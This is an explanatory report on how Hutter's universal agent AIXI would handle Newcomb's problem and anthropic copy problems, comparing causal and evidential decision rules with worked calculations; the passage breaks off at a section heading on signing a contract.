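# Newcomb-like and anthropic problems as tests of universal agents

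## What are universal agents, and why test them on Newcomb-like and anthropic problems?

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that plans with a prior over all computable environments, meaning every world whose behaviour a computer program could generate. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI combines two older theories. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that already knows the probabilities governing its world. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts data when those probabilities are unknown. AIXI follows decision theory but uses Solomonoff's predictions in place of the true probabilities.

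AIXI is incomputable, so no machine can run it exactly, and researchers use it mainly as an upper limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though they compare the gap between AIXI and engineering to the gap between thermodynamics and a working combustion engine. Scaled-down approximations exist, and one learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

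Two families of problems fit AIXI's definition badly. Philosophers were studying both long before AIXI was proposed. In a Newcomb-like problem, an agent's choice is correlated with something the choice does not cause, usually because something has predicted or copied the agent. In an anthropic problem, the agent must reason or choose without knowing which of several observers or copies it is, or which of several moments it is in.

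### The interaction loop

The agent and the environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the agent's new action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a robot as an example. The robot's actions move motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, either over a fixed lifetime of m steps or with later rewards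 counting for less.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape for its calculations.

These environments are chronological, meaning that each percept may depend on actions already taken but not on later ones. Let ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁a₂…) be the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁, a₂ and so on. This probability must be the same for any two action sequences that agree up to step t.

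The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the model does not predict. Take a single step with two possible actions, left and right. The environment supplies one set of percept probabilities for left, which add up to 1, and another set for right, which also add up to 1. The whole table therefore adds up to 2. It is not a probability distribution over pairs of action and percept, and nobody could work out from it how likely the agent is to go left. Leike objects to Hutter's older label for such environments, chronological "conditional" semimeasures, because it invites exactly this confusion. (A semimeasure is like a probability distribution except that its total may fall short of 1, which allows for programs that stop producing output.)

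### The universal prior and AIXI's formula

AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every program q that could play the part, and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program three bits shorter than another gets eight times the weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits the scheme to two old maxims: Epicurus's, to discard no hypothesis that fits the facts, and Ockham's, to prefer the simple ones. Adding up the weights of all programs that would answer a given sequence of actions with a given sequence of percepts yields the universal prior:

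ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

Here U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and it outputs each percept before it reads any later action. The programs are deterministic, but the sum also covers stochastic environments, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

At step k, with the history so far held fixed, AIXI chooses

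aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The brackets after argmax, max and Σ show the variable each ranges over. The sum rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward from now until the last step m, and ξ weights each possible future by the programs that would produce it. Each Σ averages over the percepts the environment might return, each max picks the agent's best action at that point, and argmax gives the current action with the highest resulting value. Max and Σ alternate because the agent will see each percept before it acts again.

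AIXI needs no separate learning rule, since a program drops out of the sum as soon as its output fails to match a percept that the agent has received. Suppose that only two programs survive, one three bits shorter than the other, and that one step remains. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, while the longer gives 0 for left and 5 for right. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer, so left has an expected reward of 8/9 and right 5/9, and AIXI goes left. Choosing left does not itself make either program more or less likely, because both take the action as an input and only percepts change the weights.

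Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. In a 2012 survey, Hutter also claims that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property is worth very little. Leike also showed that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave badly. The prior depends on the choice of the machine U, so a statement about what AIXI would do in some odd situation may be true for one choice of U and false for another.

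### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories, devised Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor has forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

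| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yet the agents who one-box are mostly the ones who leave with a million.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) make these two thoughts precise. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both for a single decision with an action a, a percept e, a utility u(e) and a hidden state s, which in this case is the content of the opaque box:

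EDT: choose the a that maximises Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

CDT: choose the a that maximises Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor. EDT uses the probability of the state given the action, so the action counts as evidence about the box. CDT treats the action as an intervention from outside, which cuts any link from the hidden state to the action and so leaves the probability of the state unchanged.

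Let ε be the probability that the predictor errs, the same for both choices, and measure utility in dollars. For EDT the two options come to

one box: (1 − ε) × 1,000,000

both boxes: ε × 1,001,000 + (1 − ε) × 1,000 = 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever ε is below 0.4995, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At that value both options are worth $500,500; with an error rate of 10 per cent, one box is worth $900,000 and both boxes $101,000. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. One box is then worth 1,000,000p and both boxes 1,000,000p + 1,000. This comparison doesn't depend on ε, so CDT always takes both boxes.

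*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) stresses that the EDT calculation works only if the predictor's error rate still applies to the agent after the agent has taken account of everything else it knows. Neal criticises a published vignette in which a philosophy graduate student learns that the predictor asked only whether she was one. She also knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice then provides no further evidence about the box, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to take only one box.

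Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus. Of the 931 responses to a 2009 survey of philosophers, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent favoured one-boxing. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can also grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, while holding that the act itself is irrational.

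*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) argues that the paradox comes from an incomplete description of the problem. It claims that the recommendations to take one box and to take both assume incompatible diagrams of how choice and prediction depend on each other, and that the paradox vanishes once someone specifies which diagram holds. Neal objects that a reading in which prediction and choice are independent ignores the predictor's skill, which is essential to the problem. That seems right, but a full specification still matters when the agent is AIXI, because its environments are programs and whoever poses the problem must say at which step the prediction happens and what it depends on.

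### An agent that does not know which copy it is

Suppose a laboratory switches an agent off, copies it, and starts the original in Room 1 and the copy in Room 2. The rooms look alike and the two agents have the same memories. A loudspeaker asks each agent which room it is in and offers a reward for the right answer. A policy is a function of the history, and both agents have the same history, so no policy can make the original say "Room 1" and the copy say "Room 2" except by luck. It is also unclear what the agent should expect. Treating the rooms as equally likely needs an argument, and so does any answer for the case where the laboratory makes ninety-nine copies or deletes one. (Sleeping Beauty, the best-known puzzle of this type, involves different moments instead of copies, since the subject wakes either once or twice and cannot tell which waking it is.) AIXI faces this difficulty because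 its interaction loop assumes an environment that returns one percept at a time to one agent. A complete physical description of the laboratory does not determine that percept unless the program also specifies a room.

Newcomb's problem can become an anthropic problem. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated participant is also conscious and cannot tell whether it is the real one. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box, because one-boxing in the simulation causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If the participant has even odds of being the simulation and cares only about what the real participant receives, one-boxing gains an expected $500,000 and loses an expected $500 compared with two-boxing.

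### What AIXI assumes, and what these cases break

AIXI's definition assumes that the agent is outside its environment, that there is only one of it, and that nothing predicts its choices.

In Hutter's picture, the agent's private work tapes put it outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. Leike accepts that picture for a program that plays chess or Go, but notes that it is often false in the real world, where the environment computes the agent. AIXI cannot easily correct the mistake by learning, because its prior covers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis in its prior contains AIXI.

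The formula describes only one agent, with one sequence of actions, one sequence of percepts and one total of reward. Copying the agent undermines this assumption even when each copy knows which one it is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two identical AI agents playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents run the same program and so make the same choice, but a standard agent treats the other's choice as a fixed feature of the world. In his 2012 survey, Hutter lists such matters among the largely unexplored social questions. He suggests that AIXI would probably make clones if it believed them useful, and leaves open how one AIXI would deal with another.

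The loop lets an environment learn about the agent only from actions the agent has already taken, so a predictor needs some other source, such as the agent's source code or past record. A program in AIXI's prior may well contain a forecast, but AIXI evaluates each action against that program without changing the program's weight, so it never treats the action as evidence of what the forecast was. Everitt and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of decision theory. A dualistic agent needs a function from actions to percept probabilities, and Newcomb's problem does not determine that function. Choosing P(e | a) gives EDT, while choosing the causal probability gives CDT.

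### Is the test fair?

Newcomb's problem is relevant to AIXI, though not to a specialised chess program, because Hutter claims that AIXI is a "sound and complete" theory of an optimal agent in an arbitrary computable environment. Copying a program and predicting its behaviour by running it are both computable, so the claim covers environments where these things happen. Genewein and colleagues add that, if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, AIXI's guarantee extends to all physically realisable environments, including those that contain biological intelligences. These would include an environment in which a person guesses what a machine will do next.

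AIXI is incomputable, so no computable predictor could simulate it. A defender can correctly reply that worlds with a perfect predictor or an exact copy of AIXI were never within the claim, which then covers only computable environments that interact with the agent from outside. Newcomb's problem still applies, because it only needs a predictor that is wrong slightly less than half the time. Everitt and colleagues point out that with high enough stakes such predictions are common, as when employers judge whether an employee is trustworthy, and that a predictor with access to an AI's source code could do far better. Any approximation to AIXI that somebody builds will be a computable program, which others can copy exactly and, given enough computing power, simulate exactly.

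Some philosophers dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Neal replies with a predictor that needs no new technology. It sorts participants into categories and looks up how people in each category chose before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, holding that decision theory should cover every possible decision problem, realistic or not. One can doubt that as a general standard, but AIXI's advocates have more or less accepted it for AIXI.

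Answers to these problems are hard to grade. If AIXI takes both boxes, a causal decision theorist will count that in its favour and an evidential decision theorist will count it against, and no experiment will settle who is right. But both would see a defect if the agent's definition gave no answer, if the answer depended on how someone encoded the same story as a program, or if the agent's prior ruled out the situation it is in.

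## Does AIXI take one box or two?

AIXI's definition does not by itself determine whether it takes one box or two in Newcomb's problem. When AIXI has to choose, many programs fit everything it has seen, and they predict different rewards for the same action. AIXI's choice depends on how much weight each program has.

### Three kinds of program

Suppose AIXI plays a single game at the last step of its life, so that only the payout from the boxes matters. It has heard the rules and has good evidence that the predictor is reliable. Three kinds of program fit this story. Whatever AIXI does, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 in a fixed-full program and nothing in a fixed-empty program. In an action-following program, the box is usually full if AIXI takes one box and usually empty if it takes both.

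Let f, g and p be the posterior weights of the three kinds of program (their weights after AIXI updates on its history), scaled to add up to 1. Here p no longer stands for the probability of a full box. Let e be the predictor's error rate, which the action-following programs reproduce.

| Kind of program | Weight | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-full | f | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
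| Fixed-empty | g | $0 | $1,000 |
| Action-following | p | (1 − e) × $1,000,000 | $1,000 + e × $1,000,000 |

The derivation that follows is this report's own. Weighting the three rows gives the expected payouts:

one box: 1,000,000f + (1 − e) × 1,000,000p

both boxes: 1,000,000f + e × 1,000,000p + 1,000

The last term is a plain 1,000 because two-boxing collects the transparent box under every program. Subtracting the second line from the first, AIXI takes one box exactly when (1 − 2e) × 1,000,000p is greater than 1,000, or

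p > 0.001 / (1 − 2e)

for any e below one half. The weights f and g matter only through their total, so it makes no difference whether AIXI expects to find the box full or empty.

With an error rate of 1 per cent, AIXI takes one box if p is above 0.001/0.98, or about 0.00102. If p is 0.01 and all the remaining weight is on fixed-empty programs, the expected payoff is $9,900 for one box and $1,100 for both. If p is 0.001, the figures are $990 and $1,010, so AIXI takes both. The calculation is the same as EDT's when p is 1, and when p is 0 AIXI always takes both boxes, as CDT does.

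The threshold is low because the prize is a thousand times the sure payment. Suppose that one fixed program and one action-following program hold nearly all the weight, that both fit the history equally well, and that the action-following program is d bits longer. Then p is 1/(1 + 2^d). With e at 0.01, AIXI takes one box if d is 9 or less and both boxes if d is 10 or more. If the transparent box held $1 instead of $1,000, AIXI would take one box for any d up to 19.

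### How large is p in a single game?

Participants in online forums have argued at length about this. One camp holds that good evidence about the predictor shifts AIXI's weight toward programs in which the box's contents are already fixed, so that AIXI acts like a CDT agent. For example, AIXI might first watch the predictor play a thousand games with other people, preparing each box before the player arrives and forecasting correctly nearly every time. Meanwhile, AIXI's own boxes sit closed and untouched in front of it. A short program that reproduces all this will contain something like ordinary physics, in which money stays where someone put it. A program in which the contents of one particular box depend on AIXI's action would need a special clause, which would make the program longer without explaining anything AIXI has seen.

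The same camp argues that the predictor can forecast AIXI's choice without computing AIXI's formula. It only has to notice that an agent will take both boxes if it puts nearly all its weight on hypotheses where their contents are already fixed. AIXI can follow this reasoning too, so it expects the opaque box to be empty, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. AIXI's forecast of its payout and the predictor's forecast of AIXI's choice are both correct.

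Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, reaches a related result for a different kind of agent, one that assigns probabilities to its own choice. If the predictor has no data beyond what the player has, the player should take both boxes. Taking one box is better only if the player expects the predictor's extra data to reveal enough about the choice. Even by that standard, a predictor that works from public facts about AIXI gives little reason to take one box.

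The opposing camp replies that AIXI's definition does not restrict it to ordinary physics. AIXI's environments must be chronological, meaning that a percept cannot depend on later actions. But AIXI does not observe the contents of the opaque box until after it has chosen, so a program can leave them undetermined until it receives the action. One defender argues that if the world is deterministic, a world in which AIXI takes one box must have differed from the beginning from a world in which it takes both, and a good predictor could have detected the difference. A program that reads the action and sets the box to match is then a crude description of both worlds, but it gives the correct payouts.

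If the players' choices in the thousand observed games look random, a program that stores choices and box contents separately needs about 2,000 bits for them, while one that stores a single bit per game needs about 1,000. AIXI will therefore be practically certain that forecasts match choices. Both camps accept this, but it does not fix p. The program has to generate other people's choices, because they are among AIXI's percepts, whereas AIXI's own choice is an input. For the observed games, a program can generate one bit per game and use it for both the box and the player's choice. When AIXI's turn comes, the program can generate the bit as before, which gives a fixed box, or read it from the input, which makes the program action-following. Both versions fit the earlier games equally well.

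So the first camp is right that watching the predictor does not necessarily favour action-following programs. But it has not shown that p is negligible, because that depends on whether the special clause takes ten bits or more. In most programming languages, a clause that picks out one box and one input would probably take more than that, so two-boxing is more likely for the usual sums of money. AIXI would take one box if the prize were large enough, whereas a CDT agent that is sure the contents are fixed would take both boxes however large the prize.

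No single answer holds for every version of AIXI, because the choice depends on the universal prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one can move any amount of a universal prior's weight, short of all of it, onto a chosen computable environment and still have a universal prior. Moving enough weight onto an action-following program makes AIXI take one box, and moving enough onto a fixed-empty program makes it take both. They also prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior.

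### Does repetition teach AIXI to take one box?

Some who argue that AIXI takes one box concede that it would take both in a single game, but say it would learn to take one if the game were repeated. One action usually pays $1,000,000 and the other usually pays $1,000, and even a simple trial-and-error learner can find out which pays more.

To find out, though, AIXI has to take one box at least once. If it always takes both and the predictor never errs, it always finds the opaque box empty. Fixed-empty and action-following programs both predict this, so the ratio between their weights never changes. Errors by the predictor don't help either. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a steady two-boxer finds the million about once in a hundred rounds, but a program that fills the box at random about once in a hundred rounds, whatever AIXI does, fits this record just as well. Leike and Hutter describe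 the general pattern, in which AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of other actions.

Whether AIXI will try one box depends on p and on how many rounds remain. Take an error-free predictor, and suppose that AIXI has already found an empty box, so that only fixed-empty and action-following programs are left. With n rounds to go, always taking both boxes earns 1,000n. If AIXI takes one box now, then with probability p it finds the million and can go on to collect 1,000,000n in all. Otherwise it gets nothing this round and 1,000(n − 1) from two-boxing afterwards. The trial is worthwhile exactly when

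p > 1 / (999n + 1)

For n = 1 this is the earlier threshold of 0.001. With 100 rounds left it is about one in 100,000, and with 1,000 rounds about one in a million. A single trial is also very informative, because one full box eliminates every fixed-empty program. A long game so gives AIXI a strong reason to experiment, and under many priors the one-boxing camp is right about repetition. But if p starts below the threshold, AIXI never experiments in this simplified game, because two-boxing leaves p unchanged while the threshold rises as the rounds run out.

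AIXI can also stop exploring after an unsuccessful trial. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the risky action once at the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so a Bayes-optimal agent (one that maximises expected reward under its prior) must explore early on. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will always give 0 is at least 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe 0.5, so the agent never tries the risky action again.

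Marcus Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall from the best possible value would shrink to zero in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, reports that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. So no general theorem guarantees that AIXI will discover how much one-boxing pays.

In an extreme case, Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Let the policy be "always take both boxes", and scale rewards so that $1,001,000 counts as 1. Two-boxing then earns about 0.001 a round. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy that it expects to earn more than a chosen floor, so a floor of 0.0005 is low enough here.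 This environment starts with about 0.9995 of the prior weight and keeps exactly that share, because AIXI never tests it by deviating. A dogmatic prior built around one-boxing would make AIXI take one box instead. Leike and Hutter call the universal machines behind such priors unnatural, but they also report that an attempt to define a natural machine had failed.

Repeating the game also introduces programs that have no counterpart in a single game. One of them fills the box if AIXI took one box in the previous round, which is consistent with the story of a predictor who studies the agent's record. Under this program, taking one box now causes the box to be full next time, so AIXI has an ordinary causal reason to take one box in every round except the last, when it takes both.

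An agent that always takes one box cannot distinguish this program from an action-following one, because it finds a full box every time under either. AIXI could find out only by switching. If it took both boxes after a run of one-boxing, it would get $1,001,000 under the record-based program and $1,000 under the action-following one. An AIXI that has taken one box a thousand times may therefore still take both in the final round, and its earlier success doesn't show what it would do in a single game. If AIXI's choices vary irregularly from round to round and the box's contents match each time, action-following programs gain about one bit per round on programs that have to store the contents separately. That gain offsets a hundred-bit special clause after about a hundred such rounds.

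Meulemans and colleagues note that adding a good exploration component to AIXI reduces its dependence on the prior. One such component is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. However small p is at the start, such an agent will eventually draw an action-following program, take one box and find the money, if the true environment is in its prior. But Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless near-maximal reward is attainable forever, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. In Newcomb's problem a trial costs only $1,000, but AIXI can know this only if its prior does not give much weight to environments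 where the trial has a worse outcome.

### What AIXI cannot represent

In the most troubling version of the problem, the predictor runs AIXI's own algorithm and fills the box according to the output. The box's contents match AIXI's choice because the same computation determines both, and a different output would have changed both.

No program in AIXI's mixture describes this, partly because AIXI is incomputable. But even a program containing a good approximation to AIXI would not describe it. Suppose the approximation returns "both boxes", so the program leaves the box empty. When AIXI evaluates one-boxing, it feeds "one box" to the same program, and the box is still empty because the input does not change what the approximation returned earlier. However well the program models the predictor, AIXI treats it as a program in which the box is empty whatever AIXI does.

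In Hutter's formula, the universal machine runs each program on actions that come from outside the program. Some forum arguments for one-boxing overlook this. They treat AIXI's programs as if they wrote out whole histories, including the actions, so that programs in which forecast and action disagree would lose weight and AIXI would take one box.

A more careful proposal uses programs that stop. One program fills the box and then produces no further output if AIXI takes both boxes. Another leaves the box empty and produces no further output if AIXI takes only one. The mixture includes both programs because it allows environments to end, and AIXI's sum counts a missing percept as no reward. If the first program has weight v and the second has weight w, they contribute 1,000,000v to one-boxing and 1,000w to two-boxing. Together they favour one-boxing whenever v is more than a thousandth of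 w. AIXI would then take one box partly because its environment would end under the first program if it took both.

In every game where forecast and action agreed, a program with the stopping rule produced the same percepts as the same program without it. These games therefore provide no evidence for the rule, and the extra bits needed to encode it remain a permanent penalty. The proposal's defender is mistaken in claiming that a constant amount of evidence would be enough to select programs with the rule. Here too, AIXI takes one box only if the rule is short enough.

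Hoang attributes all this to a restriction in AIXI's framework: the environment's response may depend on past data and on the action AIXI takes, but not on AIXI's policy or on how likely AIXI thinks it is to take that action. This excludes, for example, Hoang's game in which a player must choose one of n opaque boxes. A predictor knows the probability that the player gives to choosing each box, and it puts a prize in the first box whose probability is 1/n or less. The player must then expect, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, to make a choice that it considers bad.

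This result does not apply to AIXI, because no environment in its framework can respond to the probabilities AIXI assigns to its own choices. Hoang considers this exemption unrealistic, since other parts of the world can study an agent within it. AIXI would model the predictor's game as n boxes, one of which already holds a prize.

### Is AIXI a CDT agent?

Some call AIXI a CDT agent because, like CDT, it treats its action as an intervention that leaves the weights of its hypotheses unchanged. Others call it an EDT agent because it simply picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The formula alone cannot distinguish between the two descriptions, because when the action is an external input, setting it and learning it lead to the same prediction.

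A causal decision theorist rules out any influence of the present choice on a box filled yesterday. AIXI's chronological condition is weaker, because it prevents percepts from depending on later actions but places no limit on unseen facts. An action-following program, in which the box's contents depend on AIXI's choice, therefore satisfies the condition as long as the box stays closed. If AIXI looks inside before choosing, the contents become a past percept, and no program that satisfies the condition can make them depend on the choice.

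AIXI is therefore best described as a CDT agent that gets its causal beliefs from the universal prior and its percepts. In a single game with ordinary stakes, those beliefs probably lead it to take both boxes. When it takes one box in a last round, it does so because it gives enough weight to programs in which its action fills the box or in which taking both boxes ends the world. Neither kind of program correctly describes how the predictor works.

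## How do causal and evidential planning differ over a sequence of decisions?

AIXI's formula treats each action as an input from outside, so whether an action is evidence about the world never comes up. An agent that also predicts its own behaviour has to address this question, which gets harder when the agent makes several decisions in a row. The agent could treat only its next action as evidence, or everything it plans to do later as well. Everitt and colleagues wrote a planning rule for each option and another for causal decision theory, then ran all three on variants of Newcomb's problem and on a problem about a parasite.

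### A model that predicts the agent too

The model contains a hidden state s, which the agent cannot see and which may influence both its actions and its percepts. In Newcomb's problem, s is again the content of the opaque box, and in the parasite problem it is whether the agent is infected. The agent's environment model, written μ, gives a probability to each hidden state together with each history:

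μ(s, a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = μ(s) · μ(a₁ | s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂) · …

AIXI's environments supply only the percept factors. The action factors are the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour in each hidden state, such as how likely it is, if infected, to pet a kitten. The agent knows μ but not the hidden state s or its own future actions. Everitt and colleagues assume that μ is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, so they set aside AIXI's problem of learning which environment it is in.

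They also require every action to have a positive probability in every hidden state. An agent that was certain not to take an action could not work out what that action would be evidence of, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. This requirement makes the model slightly wrong about any deterministic agent, since it gives some probability to actions that the agent's policy will not produce.

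Conditioning on an action can also mislead when the action has positive probability. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If the agent takes the best action, it is probably damaged. An evidential calculation counts that damage against the best action and may rank the poor one higher.

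### Three values for one policy

Let h be the history so far, a the next action, u(e) the utility of a percept e and m the last step of the agent's life. All three rules value a policy π with the same recursion:

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

Here V(hae) is the value of carrying on with the policy from the new history, and it is zero after step m. The rules differ in the probability P(e) of the next percept:

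action-evidential: P(e) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)

policy-evidential: P(e) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a, π) · μ(e | s, h, a, π)

causal: P(e) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

The action-evidential agent updates its belief about s on the action it is about to take. The policy-evidential agent updates on its whole plan up to step m, including what it would do in situations most of which will never occur. It does this by conditioning on the set of all histories that fit the plan. The causal agent does not update its belief about s on its next action. Meulemans and colleagues later chose the action-evidential rule for their universal agent.

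Each rule recommends only time-consistent policies. A policy is time-consistent if, at every history, it picks the action with the highest value at that point, given that the agent will follow the same policy afterwards. An agent that plans in any other way will change its mind when the time comes. Without this requirement, an agent that treats its policy as evidence and dislikes rain might plan to do something very improbable whenever it rains, because histories with rain are less likely given that plan. But once it was raining, the improbable action would usually not be the best one, so the plan would not be time-consistent.

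The evidential approach gives two rules because later actions can carry information about s. An action set by intervention gives no such information, because the intervention deletes the factor μ(a | s, h). If the agent intervenes on all its future actions, the factors for those actions disappear and the probabilities of the later percepts sum to 1, which leaves exactly the causal line above. Everitt and colleagues prove this equality for every history, so there is only one causal rule.

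The proof covers only the next percept, and the causal rule behaves oddly when a payoff comes later. All three agents treat the past actions in h as evidence, including those that the causal agent treated as interventions when it chose them. Suppose an agent picks its boxes at step 1 but gets the money at step 2, after an uninformative percept. When the causal agent plans at step 1, it values step 2 using the belief it will hold then, which already counts its choice as evidence. If the predictor errs 1 per cent of the time, the agent values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it would take one box merely because the payment was a step late. A rule that let only percepts change the belief about s would avoid this. The examples that follow also avoid it, because the payoff comes straight after the choice that carries evidence.

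Causal planning also depends on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. If the modeller merges all the hidden states into one and treats the contents of the box as a chance outcome determined after the action, the probabilities of actions and percepts stay the same. Both evidential agents therefore behave as before, but the causal agent now takes one box, as the action-evidential agent does. The two models differ in the same way as AIXI's fixed programs and its action-following ones. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

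### Looking into the box first

In "Newcomb with looking", the agent may look into the opaque box at step 1, at no cost, and chooses its boxes at step 2. Looking is equally likely whether the box is full or empty, so it is not itself evidence. With a prior of one half that the box is full and an error rate of 1 per cent, the six possible policies have these values in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
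|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

The policy "look, take one box" has an expected value of $990,000 on policy evidence, because an agent that takes one box whatever it sees has very probably found a full one. But the agent cannot carry out this plan. Once it has looked, its choice provides no further evidence about the box's contents, so it takes both boxes. This gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 instead of $0 if it is empty. The only plan for looking that it would follow through on is "look, take both", which has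 an expected value of $11,000, so it prefers not to look. The action-evidential agent also avoids looking, while the causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking.

Evidential agents would even pay to stay ignorant. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), considers a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time and calculates that an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look in the box, the difference between the $900,000 it expects from one-boxing without looking and the $101,000 it expects from looking and taking both. This is a policy-evidential price, because Wells's agent expects to two-box if it looks and treats that as evidence that the box is empty. With the table's even prior, an action-evidential agent would pay only up to $399,000, since it expects to find the box full half the time.

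AIXI would take both boxes after looking, whatever its prior, as long as it expects to receive the money it has seen, because even an action-following program has to settle the contents when AIXI looks. Whether AIXI looks in the first place does depend on its prior. Let p again be the weight of the action-following programs, and let q be the probability that they show AIXI a full box if it looks. With an error rate of 1 per cent, staying ignorant and taking one box beats looking and taking both when

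(0.99 − q) · p > 0.001

If those programs always show an empty box, p must exceed about 0.00101. If they show a full box half the time, the threshold is about 0.00204. When p is above the threshold, AIXI avoids looking, and its reason is causal. Under these programs, looking fixes the box's contents, which AIXI's choice would otherwise have determined.

In the better-known transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot avoid seeing what is in the boxes. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces this version to Allan Gibbard and William Harper and points out that causal and evidential agents both tend to end up poor in it. Some updateless procedures take only one box even when they can see that it is full.

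### Signing a contract first

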